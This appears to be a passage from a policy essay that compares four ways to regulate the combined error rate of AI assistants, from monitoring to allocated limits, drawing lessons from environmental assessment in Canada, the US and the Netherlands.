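| Monitoring the total | 1 and 2 | Officials publish the results and do nothing |
| Strategic assessment of a sector | 1 to 3 | Later decisions ignore the findings |
| Cumulative assessment by each company | 1 to 4 | Companies define the problem narrowly |
| Limits with allocation | 1 to 5 | Sources that are hard to control escape |

*Monitoring* needs something to protect and a way to count, but not an agreed limit. It can measure the effect of all assistants together without anyone having to work out which company caused each error. The main risk is that no one acts on the results, as happened with the data on disturbed land in British Columbia until a court did. Watkins and colleagues stress that an assessment makes companies accountable only if they report to a body that can demand changes. Monitoring may also miss the people who are worst served. A test in the main language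 alone would miss the minority in the earlier example, just as America's air monitors miss some polluted places.

*Strategic assessment* also needs some idea of how much error is too much, so that officials can compare policies. In the imaginary country, the authority could examine whether the public broadcaster should let AI companies use its articles. If that cut the error rate from 10 to 8 percent, it would prevent 400,000 wrong answers a week, but the broadcaster might also get fewer visits. The government can make this choice without restricting what anyone says. Experience with environmental assessment suggests that officials may then set the study aside unless the law ties later decisions to it. AI products also change quickly, so a two-year study could describe products that no longer exist.

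*Cumulative assessment by each company*, which Šucha proposes, requires a company to work out its own contribution as well as everyone else's. It would probably fail in the same way as Canadian project assessments, where applicants did only the work they needed to get approval. Something similar has already happened with AI. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) describes how American environmental statements became piecemeal justifications for projects, and finds the same flaws in AI paperwork. In China, companies must file descriptions of their algorithms with the government. Two researchers read part of one filing, on how the social network Weibo ranks popular searches, and concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what that part said.

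*Limits with allocation* require all five premises to hold, including the least likely one. Where a government could lawfully impose them, perhaps for voting information in Europe, they would probably work best on the large assistants, much as the Chesapeake Bay limits worked best on sewage works. They would probably work less well on models that people download and run themselves, as they did on farms. Companies might also ask for credit for improvements they expect from their next model, and granting that kind of credit was the mistake that undid the Dutch nitrogen programme. If the authority divided the limit according to current use, the largest companies would get most of it, and a newcomer with a more accurate assistant would have to wait for room under the limit.
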